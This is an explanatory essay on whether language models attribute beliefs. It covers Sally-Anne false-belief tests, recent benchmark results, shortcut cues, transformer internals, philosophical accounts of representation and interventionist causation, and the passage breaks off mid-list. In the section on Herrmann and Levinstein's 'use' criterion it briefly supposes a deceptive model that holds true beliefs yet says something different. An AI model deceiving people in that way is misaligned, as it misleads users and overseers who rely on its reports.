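# The causal-role requirement on belief attribution, and what interventions on language models show

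## False-belief tests and the inside of a language model

The false-belief task, from developmental psychology, tests whether someone can keep track of what another person believes when that belief is wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is "basket", because Sally did not see the move. A respondent who goes by where the marble actually is says "box".

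Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer "basket" too. Researchers disagree about what that answer shows. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states *theory of mind*. One view of it, representationalism, holds that attributing a belief takes an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. On this view, a model that answers "basket" is attributing a belief to Sally only if a state inside the model represents her as believing that the marble is in the basket, and that state helps produce the answer because of what it represents. The second condition is the causal-role requirement. Researchers can look for such a state in a language model, unlike in a child, by overwriting some of the model's internal numbers mid-computation and checking whether the answer changes.

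In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is at the playground. They then asked the children where Maxi would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. A 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the dolls Sally and Anne.

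The test works only if the belief is false. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, "box" would be correct, and a child with no notion of belief could give that answer just by saying where the marble is. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) adopts two requirements for any such test: the other person's mental state must differ from the respondent's own, and no simpler process may be enough for success. The Sally story meets the first requirement by design. It is much harder to rule out a simpler process that produces "basket", especially for a system that has processed a large share of what people have written about Sally.

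### What a correct answer leaves open

Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, but Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such stories made models fail. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews both sides. The newest results show strong but uneven performance on simple beliefs and a steep fall on nested ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92% of questions about a single character's belief, but 32.5% of questions with four nested beliefs, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 60% and 72.5% on the single-belief questions. People correctly answered about 9% of questions with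 four and five layers, though they could not reread the stories. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on household tasks where each agent sees only part of what happens, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly inferred 99.4% of the agents' beliefs and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly inferred 71.2%.

A model could answer "basket" without tracking Sally's belief by relying on memory, since false-belief stories and their answers are common in training text. Using new names and objects rules out verbatim recall, but the model might still have learned a template: if someone puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it, the answer is the original place. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) lists a learned template as a separate possibility from memorised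 stories and from a general ability.

De Haan and colleagues found behaviour that looks much like this. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, had perfect scores on the ordinary Sally-Anne stories. They then gave Claude, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, a story in which Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but retracted this when they asked why. On two other alterations, GPT-5 got half marks on one and zero on the other, and the remaining models scored zero on both. In one of these failures, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and gave the stock answer, which the alteration had made wrong. De Haan and colleagues think the two alterations are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. They do not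 attribute the results to pattern matching, and they point out that recognising a famous test would not explain why the same models also improved on quite different tasks.

A model might also rely on a shallow cue in the wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 192 versions of 12 stories. In half the versions, the main character sees the object move and so has a true belief about where it is. The final sentence either names the mental state ("X thinks the book is in the ...") or only implies it ("X goes to get the book from the ..."). The word "thinks" raised accuracy when the belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true. The researchers attribute this to people mostly writing "thinks" when a belief is false and "knows" otherwise. On this explanation, a model that has learned the pattern will favour the location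 where the object is not, regardless of what the character saw. Memorisation of the stories is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers searched the training data of two of the model families and did not find the scenarios.

In that study, larger models got better at false-belief stories and worse at true-belief ones, so testing only the false-belief stories would have shown only improvement. Still, the fact that a cue shifts a model's answer does not show that the model relies only on that cue. Kouwenhoven and colleagues make this point, and adults also find the true-belief versions somewhat harder.

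Questions about nested beliefs also allow shortcuts. You et al. found that for 85% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a benchmark whose questions nest beliefs up to four deep, the correct answer was also the answer to a simpler question, either one with fewer layers of belief or one about where the object ended up. A respondent can therefore answer these questions correctly while ignoring most of the characters.

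Neither a right answer nor a wrong one on a false-belief test proves whether a belief-tracking state is present. A child may fail because she misunderstood the question. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for models in *Agentic Large Language Models*: a model that cannot produce the required answer format may still assign the higher probability to the right location. Sahin and colleagues note that adults sometimes fail altered stories too.

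### What a representational criterion adds

One response is that all this matters only as advice for writing better tests. On a *behavioural criterion*, a system attributes beliefs if its answers fit what the characters believe across a wide enough range of situations, and there is no further fact to look for. De Haan and colleagues adopt this criterion for their purposes, treating acting as if one had a skill as the same thing as having it. A *representational criterion* also takes into account what goes on inside the system.

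Hu and colleagues use an example to show why somemight want more than behavioural evidence. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and checks whether the animal touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its sensory field, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

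A defender of the behavioural criterion can easily answer the robot example by putting the dot on somebody else's forehead, which would make the robot fail. Better tests do catch crude tricks. The disagreement is about a system that passes every variation anyone tries. Representationalists think two systems could give the same answers to every possible story while only one of them attributes beliefs, so they want evidence from inside the system. The behavioural criterion rules out that possibility by definition.

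A representational criterion does not require a model to match the computations behind human behaviour, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from matching the behaviour itself. A model could represent Sally's belief in a way no human brain does. Requiring the human way would be awkward anyway, since, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, psychologists have not settled whether people apply a theory of other minds, simulate them, or do both.

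Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish what a model's internal numbers *encode* from what the model *uses*. Researchers might be able to read from those numbers where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer. The textbook rates the behavioural evidence on theory of mind in language models as extensive, and the evidence on both encoding and use as sparse.

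Philosophers also distinguish two things that the word "representation" tends to conflate. The *vehicle* is the physical item that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a firing pattern in a brain, or numbers in a computer's memory. The *content* is what the item is about. "The marble is in the basket" has the same content whether it is written in chalk or sent in Morse code. In a language model, the vehicle would be some pattern in the *activations*, the numbers the network computes at one point while processing an input.

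Finding an internal pattern that affects a model's answer is generally easier than determining the pattern's content. Suppose a pattern makes the answer "basket" more likely. Its content might be that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, but it might equally be that the marble started out in the basket, or that "basket" is the next word to produce. In this one story, all three go with the same answer. Only the first would make the pattern a *belief-attributing state*, which is an internal state whose content is that some agent believes something.

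Such a state also differs from a belief the system itself holds. Anyone who follows the story has to remember that the marble is in the box while representing Sally as thinking otherwise. Van Duijn and colleagues call this better-informed perspective the omniscient reader's. If a model has its own belief about the marble, it believes the marble is in the box. The content of the belief-attributing state is that Sally *believes* the marble is in the basket, and a system can have that state without accepting that the marble is there. The separate dispute over whether language models believe anything can stay open here, because a state could in principle track Sally's belief inside a system that has no beliefs of its own.

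### From the story to the word "basket"

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and the experiments on belief intervene on particular parts of them. The question in the Sally story can be turned into an unfinished sentence, and the model has to supply the next word: "Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back and looks for her marble in the".

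The text enters the network as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that at this stage encodes little more than which token it is. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that several research groups have used for this work, has 48 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

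*new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block*

The running vector at a token position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer only adds to it, so an early layer can write information that a much later layer reads, and an experimenter can read or overwrite the vector at any point between them.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. *Attention heads* are the components that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position up to and including that one. It measures how well the query matches each key by multiplying the two number by number and summing the products. It then turns these sums into weights that add up to one, and uses them to bring over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Researchers say that a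 head *attends* to the positions with large weights. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 40 heads in every layer, 1,920 in all.

Attention runs only backwards, so the network computes everything at the word "basket" without any input from the later sentence about Anne. The residual stream there can record that Sally put her marble in the basket, but not that anyone moved it. A state representing that Sally's belief is now out of date can exist only at later positions. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) points out that because the question comes after the story, a model processes the story with no information about what the question will be, so it is useful for the model to store information at the story's tokens in a form that later positions can fetch.

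The model predicts the answer at the last token, the final "the". After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at that position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of "basket" divided by the probability of "box" equals *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so a lead of 2.3 makes "basket" about ten times as likely to come next. Researchers often use these scores without having the model generate any text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two location words and took the more probable one as the answer. Sahin and colleagues tracked the logit difference, which can reveal that an intervention moved the model towards "box" even when "basket" remains more probable.

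Sahin and colleagues examined 26 attention heads in layers 42 to 46 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, near the end of the model. From the final token, these heads attended mainly to the old location when a character had missed the move, and mainly to the new location when the character had seen it. In the Sally story, heads like these would copy "basket" from the first sentence into the residual stream at the final "the", raising the logit for "basket".

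That explains where the word came from, but not why the heads attended to the basket rather than the box. Their queries depend on what earlier layers wrote at the final position, so something there must differ between the story in which Sally leaves the room and the one in which she stays to watch. The difference could be a representation of what she believes, or a simpler signal that merely selects the older of two locations. Researchers can begin to find out with activation patching, in which they replace the activations at that position with ones from a run in which Sally stayed and check whether the model's answer changes to "box".

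## What it means to require that a belief-carrying state cause the answer

If the patched model does switch from "basket" to "box", something at the final position made a difference to the answer. The causal-role requirement is stricter than that. In full:

*In answering a question, a system attributes to an agent the belief that p only if the system has an internal state whose content is that the agent believes that p, and that state helps produce the answer because it has that content.*

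A system can fail this requirement in three ways. It may have no state with that content. It may have one that plays no part in producing the answer. Or the state may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to what it represents, as a dictionary can hold a door open because it is heavy. The words "helps produce" allow for other contributors, since a model also has to register the question and the fact that Sally wants her marble. "Only if" makes this a necessary condition, so a system that meets it might still fail to attribute beliefs for some other reason.

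### The argument in four premises

The case for the requirement draws on several philosophers, and it is easier to assess with the premises laid out:

1. Two systems could give the same answers to every possible question about what characters believe, although only one of them attributes beliefs.
2. If so, the difference between the two lies in how they produce their answers.
3. What makes a process one of attributing the belief that p is that a state with the content "this agent believes that p" takes part in it.
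4. A state takes part, in the relevant sense, only if it helps cause the answer because of its content.

The requirement follows from these four premises. Premise 2 looks fairly safe, though someone who thinks that only conscious systems can be attributed beliefs could dispute it, because the two systems might differ in what they experience even if they process everything the same way. The other three premises need more support.

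### Right answers from a lookup table

The best-known support for premise 1 is a thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which defends *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. English has finitely many words, so only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each further sentence from the person, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the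 intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

One could build the same thing for belief tests, with a table that lists every story and question of up to, say, 200 words beside the answer a careful reader would give. The table would answer every variation within that length correctly, including the Sally story, the version in which she stays to watch, and the mislabelled shoe box, which Claude got wrong.

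Block's lookup table could never physically exist, so some people will put little trust in intuitions about it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, premise 1 loses its best example. Block had already considered one possible sign of this in the machine's behaviour, its inability to discuss this morning's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either.

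The table shows that right answers can have the wrong causes, and this point does not depend on language models being tables of this kind. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible game tree. The network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which a list of memorised sequences could not explain.

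Block's lookup-table example supports premise 1 but leaves premise 3 open. Block concludes only that one kind of processing disqualifies a system, and does not say which kinds qualify. He also imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but have very different psychological machinery, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason.

The table's entry for the Sally story causes the answer, and it varies with what Sally believes, because the version in which she stays has a different entry. Block's machine would therefore meet a requirement that the answer have an internal cause that varies with Sally's belief. It would not meet a requirement that the answers to different questions share such a cause, because "Where will she look?", "Where does she think it is?" and "Will the empty basket surprise her?" each have their own entry, and editing one leaves the others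 unchanged.

### One belief at work while another sits idle

The usual source for premise 3 is Jerry Fodor, who holds in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that to believe it will rain is to stand in a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means it will rain. Wanting it to rain would be a different relation to the same representation. Fodor also holds that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations. On this account, a reader who attributes a belief to Sally has a representation that means *Sally believes the marble is in the basket*. Together with a representation of what Sally wants, it leads the reader to say "basket". Fodor argues for the account largely on the grounds that it would explain why everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour so well. It is therefore an explanatory hypothesis that a rival explanation could displace.

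Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, spelled out what people ordinarily assume when they say that a belief caused something. They call this assumption *propositional modularity*. It holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief without the rest changing. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

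Discreteness also allows one belief or desire to cause a conclusion or action while another that would have been sufficient plays no part. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one Clouseau reasoned from. The same goes for action. Alice wants to send some e-mail from her office and to talk to her research assistant there. She may go only to talk to the assistant, although the e-mail alone would have been enough reason to go.

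Ramsey and colleagues built a small network to show what a system without this structure might look like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. Every weight helped store many sentences at once, so Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence caused a particular answer. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the differences between the two networks were spread throughout, with no identifiable part that stored the new sentence. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs.

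Critics pointed out that the discrete states might exist but be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of one sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a hidden encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to the critics to find one.

That concession gives a test. Researchers should look for the part of a network's state that carries one proposition, alter it alone, and check that the answers that depend on it change while the others stay put. For attributed beliefs, imagine that Sally also thinks Anne is in the garden, when Anne has in fact gone upstairs. A model with discrete belief-attributing states should then behave as follows:

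| What the researcher changes | Where will Sally look for her marble? | Where will Sally look for Anne? | Where is the marble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | basket | garden | box |
| Sally's belief about the marble | box | garden | box |
| Sally's belief about Anne | basket | upstairs | box |

The last column shows whether the change also altered the model's own information about the marble. If every change that flipped one answer also disrupted the others, the model would resemble the 1990 network.

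Ramsey and colleagues also argued that a pattern of activation can't be a belief, because it vanishes as soon as the input does, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. This argument carries less weight here, because a belief attributed to Sally needs to last only as long as the story, and a transformer can use what it computed at earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

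Premise 4 owes most to William Ramsey's later work. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey discusses the firing pin of a gun. Its movement carries information about the trigger and causes the shot, but adding that the pin *represents* the trigger explains nothing. Something counts as a representation only if its standing for something helps to explain what it does in the system. Yetman quotes Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Machine-learning researchers already use "representation" this broadly, applying it to almost any intermediate activation.

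### Harding's three criteria and Herrmann and Levinstein's four

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophers' demands into measurements. A pattern of activations represents some property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
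- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Let the property *Z* be where Sally thinks the marble is, and let *h* be the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

where *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H(Z | h)* is what remains once *h* is known. To estimate it, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that guesses *Z* from *h*. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If "basket" and "box" are equally common, *H(Z)* is one bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8.

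To test for use, the researcher removes only the information about *Z* and checks whether the model does worse. Removing only that information is hard. In Harding's example, a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Erasing whether "man" and "children" are singular or plural might also damage the model's analysis of the sentence, and the model could then fail to choose "waves" for that reason. Similarly, erasing information about Sally's belief might also erase information about where the marble started.

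Interventions can also test whether a state misrepresents Sally's belief. If the model wrongly answers "box", and nudging the state towards "basket" corrects the answer, then the state misrepresented Sally's belief. Although her belief is false, a state that attributes it to her is correct, and the state misrepresents her belief only when it attributes a different one to her.

Suppose a network answers wrongly whenever the story mentions a window. It may be misrepresenting the character's belief in those stories, or correctly representing some odd property that matches the belief in all the others, so it is not obvious what would make the representation mistaken. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss this problem and suggest that a simpler algorithm may explain the network better even where it fits imperfectly. Yetman would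 drop the misrepresentation criterion altogether. A map of Toronto that has only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them, so errors in a representation do not by themselves explain failure.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are interested in a language model's own beliefs, so they look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. All four criteria come in degrees, and each changes somewhat when the belief is Sally's rather than the model's.

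*Accuracy* means that the tag is mostly right about claims the model should know. For attributed beliefs, the standard is what the character believes rather than what is true. False-belief stories distinguish the two, since a truth tag would mark "the marble is in the box" as true, while a belief-attributing state would mark it as something Sally rejects. Accuracy on its own is weak evidence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

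*Coherence* requires the tags to be consistent with one another and to survive rephrasing. Tags are inconsistent if they represent a character as both having and lacking the same belief, but the beliefs themselves can conflict. A model following the Sally story must be able to represent "basket" for Sally and "box" for Anne together. And because people sometimes contradict themselves, a reader can coherently think that Sally believes both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't.

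*Uniformity* means that the model encodes truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or the sizes of numbers. For belief attribution, the counterpart is a single encoding that works for Sally's marble, Maxi's chocolate and a colleague who missed an e-mail about a meeting. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic criterion, because a set of different encodings for different subjects might still track the truth, but researchers could do little with it.

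Finally, *use* means that the tag affects the output in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this is difficult to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would say quite different things. Use is easier to test for beliefs the model attributes to others, because if Sally wants her marble, each belief she might have about its location implies a definite answer to where she will look.

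### Whether content does any of the causing

"Because of its content" is the hardest phrase in the requirement to make sense of. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered just the same if they had meant something else, or nothing. A language model's later layers seem to be like the glass. They multiply and add numbers, and the arithmetic would be the same whether or not those numbers represented anything about Sally. If content had to affect the network in addition to those numbers, no state of the network would qualify, and neither would any state of a brain, since neurons respond to voltages and chemicals.

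Fodor answers that computers show how causes and meanings can correspond. A calculator's circuits respond only to the physical form of its symbols, but its designers built it so that operations on those forms produce results that make sense given what the symbols mean. This explains why a state's effects *fit* its content, but a critic can still say that the form alone causes those effects.

Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Pressing a doorbell is the *triggering cause* of the ringing, because it makes the bell ring now. The electrician's wiring is the *structuring cause*, because it explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than opening a gate. Dretske argues that when an animal learns, an inner state can come to control a movement because it indicates something, such as the presence of food. What the state indicates is then part of the structuring cause. Training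 might do the same for a language model. If later layers came to rely on a state because it tracked characters' beliefs and so improved the model's predictions of text about people, the state's content would explain why it affects the answer.

Overwriting activations in a finished model does not test this, because it identifies triggering causes. Finding the structuring cause would require studying how training produced the connection. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024)
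point out a complication in *Are Language Models Rational?* The first stage of training rewards a model only for matching text, so by that standard an internal state does its job if it helps predict text, whether or not it is true. A state could therefore owe its influence to tracking what authors tend to write about people like Sally, rather than what such a person would believe. They think later training for truthfulness can change the standard.

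Stephen Yablo's principle of *proportionality* is more useful to experimenters. It requires a cause to be specific enough to bring about its effect, but no more specific than that. *Mental Causation* (1992) gives the example of a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at crimson too. "Because it was coloured" would be too general, since she would have ignored blue.

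Suppose a researcher replaces the numbers in Qwen's residual stream at the final "the" with vectors from many other versions of the story, which have different names, wordings and reasons for leaving the room. The answer stays "basket" when the character in the other version thinks the marble is in the basket, and changes when she thinks it is in the box. The exact numbers are then like scarlet, more specific than the effect needed, and a broader property that the "basket" vectors share is like red.

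That broader property may not be a content about Sally's belief. The property "points to the older location" might group the vectors in exactly the same way, and we could distinguish the two only by using stories where they group the vectors differently. A critic can also say that the vectors share a direction in activation space and that this direction causes the answer. Yablo's reasoning depends on scarlet being a way of being red. It is less clear that a list of numbers is, in the same sense, a way of representing Sally's belief, because what the numbers represent may depend on things outside the network, such as its training.

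Another view is that a state's content comes from its causal role. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that receives two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. If the inputs and outputs already have meanings, an intermediate state can represent "the second two match" by responding to matches in that pair and affecting the output accordingly. On this view, content and cause no longer compete. But if content is causal role, saying that a state causes an answer because of its content risks being empty, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing power. The claim is less empty the more inputs and outputs the role includes. If the same state responds to many signs of what Sally saw and affects several kinds of answer, citing its content connects one answer to all the others.

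### Beliefs without an inner cause

Some philosophers reject premise 3. According to Daniel Dennett's *interpretivism*, a system has whatever beliefs we must attribute to it to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to a competitor, thinks it should get its queen out early. This description helps opponents, who can count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no part of the program encodes that rule, and the early queen moves result from everything else the program does. Dennett's view suggests that a model could attribute a belief to Sally in the same way, with no single state that carries the attribution.

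Eric Schwitzgebel's *dispositionalism* leads to a similar result in a different way. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel says that believing something means having, near enough, the dispositions people associate with believing it, which cover what a person would do, say, infer and feel. Someone with only some of these dispositions is an in-between case, and there need not be a hidden fact that settles whether they believe it. By this standard, a model that answers "basket" but does not predict that Sally will be surprised to find the basket empty only partly attributes the belief to her. Schwitzgebel's list includes conscious experiences, so a language model might never match it fully.

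Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reply in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychology has found regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs. For example, people often keep a belief after they learn that the evidence for it was made up. A list of dispositions can record this but does not explain it. The reply works better for people than for language models, because it relies on a large body of evidence about human belief, and researchers are still trying to find out whether anything comparable lies behind a model's answers.

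The debate about *having* beliefs also does not carry over directly to *attributing* them. Even if Dennett is right that Sally's belief is only a pattern in her behaviour, a person who notices the pattern might do so using an inner state that represents Sally. Showing that attributing a belief is also only a pattern in behaviour would require a further argument.

The requirement can be read in two ways. On the *constitutive* reading, a system without the right inner cause does not attribute beliefs, however well it answers. On the *evidential* reading, attribution might consist in something else, such as a broad set of dispositions, but inner causes are the best evidence for it. Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside on evidential grounds. They grant that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, and that people understood one another for millennia without looking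 inside anyone's head. But they argue that language models offer less behaviour to go on than people do, and far better access to the inside. The point about access still holds, but the point about behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now also act as agents, as in the household tasks of Yin and colleagues.

The two readings differ on what a negative result shows. Suppose researchers search thoroughly inside a model that passes every behavioural test and find no state that carries characters' beliefs. On the constitutive reading, the model does not attribute beliefs. On the evidential reading, its behaviour is still evidence that it does, though one source of support is missing. On both readings, a positive result supports the claim that the model attributes beliefs.

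The evidential reading is easier to defend, because the constitutive one needs premise 3, and neither of the main supports for that premise is strong enough. Block's table shows that some ways of producing answers disqualify a system, but not that only one way will do. Propositional modularity may well be what common sense assumes, but common sense could be wrong about how beliefs work even if beliefs exist. Ramsey and colleagues themselves note that astronomers before Copernicus were badly mistaken about the planets, which existed anyway, whereas phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, did not exist. They call it a judgment call whether a mistaken theory is wrong about the nature of its objects or about their existence.

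### Five conditions

On either reading, we need a way to tell whether a given state in a model has the right causal role. The requirement divides into five conditions, which have different supporters and can fail separately.

1. The *information condition* is that the state varies with what the agent in the story believes. Harding's information criterion says this directly, and so does Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy once the character's beliefs take the place of the truth. It is the least controversial condition and nobody thinks it is enough. As Hofweber and colleagues remark, tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow does not know anything about it.

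2. The *dependence condition* is that changing the state while holding the rest fixed changes the answer in the way its content predicts. Both versions of "use" support it, as does Fodor's account of thinking as a causal sequence. The link between causing an outcome and being able to change it by intervening comes from James Woodward's interventionism. Yetman adds that the change has to suit the content: somebody who mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not the information in it.

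3. The *ordinary-operation condition* is that the effect found by intervening runs through the processes that produce answers when nobody intervenes. Clouseau's belief about the hotel *could* have led him to suspect the butler, and yet on this occasion it may have played no part. Block's argument also concerns how a system actually produces its behaviour, and Yetman requires a representation to have a role in the mechanism that drives it.

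4. The *content condition* is that the agent's belief makes the difference to the answer, and not something that merely goes along with it in the test stories. William Ramsey's firing pin and Dretske's soprano are the reasons for having this condition. Yablo's proportionality suggests how to test it, and Harding builds a version of it into the demand that an intervention leave all other information alone.

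5. The *breadth condition* is that the same state serves several kinds of output, such as belief reports and predictions of action. Block's table fails here if it fails anywhere. Yetman argues for breadth on the ground that a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, and Schwitzgebel's dispositions are broad by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity is a near relative, though it concerns different subjects and not different kinds of output. This is the condition with the least agreement behind it, because Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. By those criteria, a state could represent Sally's belief for the purpose of predicting where she will look, and for no other.

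## How an intervention tests whether an answer depends on an internal state

Of the five conditions, dependence is the one that interventions test most directly. It requires the answer to change *in the way the state's content predicts*, so a researcher has to work out beforehand what the new answer should be. That takes a hypothesis about how the model gets from the story to the answer. A simple one has four variables:

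- *OldPlace* is where Sally put her marble.
- *NewPlace* is where the marble ends up.
- *Saw* is whether she saw it move.
- *Belief* is where she thinks it is. It equals *NewPlace* if *Saw* is yes and *OldPlace* if *Saw* is no.

The answer to "Where will Sally look?" is then the value of *Belief*. In the *base story*, someone moves an object from a basket to a box without Sally seeing. In the *source story*, she sees someone move an object from a drawer to a shelf.

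| | *Saw* | *OldPlace* | *NewPlace* | *Belief* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base story | no | basket | box | basket | "basket" |
| Source story | yes | drawer | shelf | shelf | "shelf" |

A real model could store both places, and whether Sally saw the move, without ever combining them into anything like *Belief*. Researchers intervene on the model to look for activations that behave like these variables.

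### Counterfactual dependence and Woodward's conditions

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version of the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Philosophers call this *counterfactual dependence*. In the base story, the answer "basket" depends on Sally's missing the move, because the algorithm would have answered "box" had she seen it. The answer does not depend on where the marble ended up, because the algorithm would still have answered "basket" if Anne had hidden the marble in a cupboard.

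A claim about what would have happened if C had been different is ambiguous until we say how C came to be different. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. If the barometer had stayed high because the pressure stayed high, there would have been no storm. If somebody had held the needle high, the storm would have come anyway, which shows that the barometer does not cause storms. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, *P(storm | low reading)* is the probability of a storm given that we observe a low reading, while *P(storm | do(low reading))* is the probability given that somebody has set the needle to low.

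Interventionism builds this into the definition of a cause. According to Woodward (2007), X causes Y if and only if there are possible interventions on X under which X and Y would be correlated. Much then depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, which come from Woodward's work, for an intervention on X with respect to Y:

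1. The intervention alone sets the value of X, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this rule if taking a pill makes patients feel better even though the drug does nothing.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle breaks this rule.
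4. The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path that runs through X.

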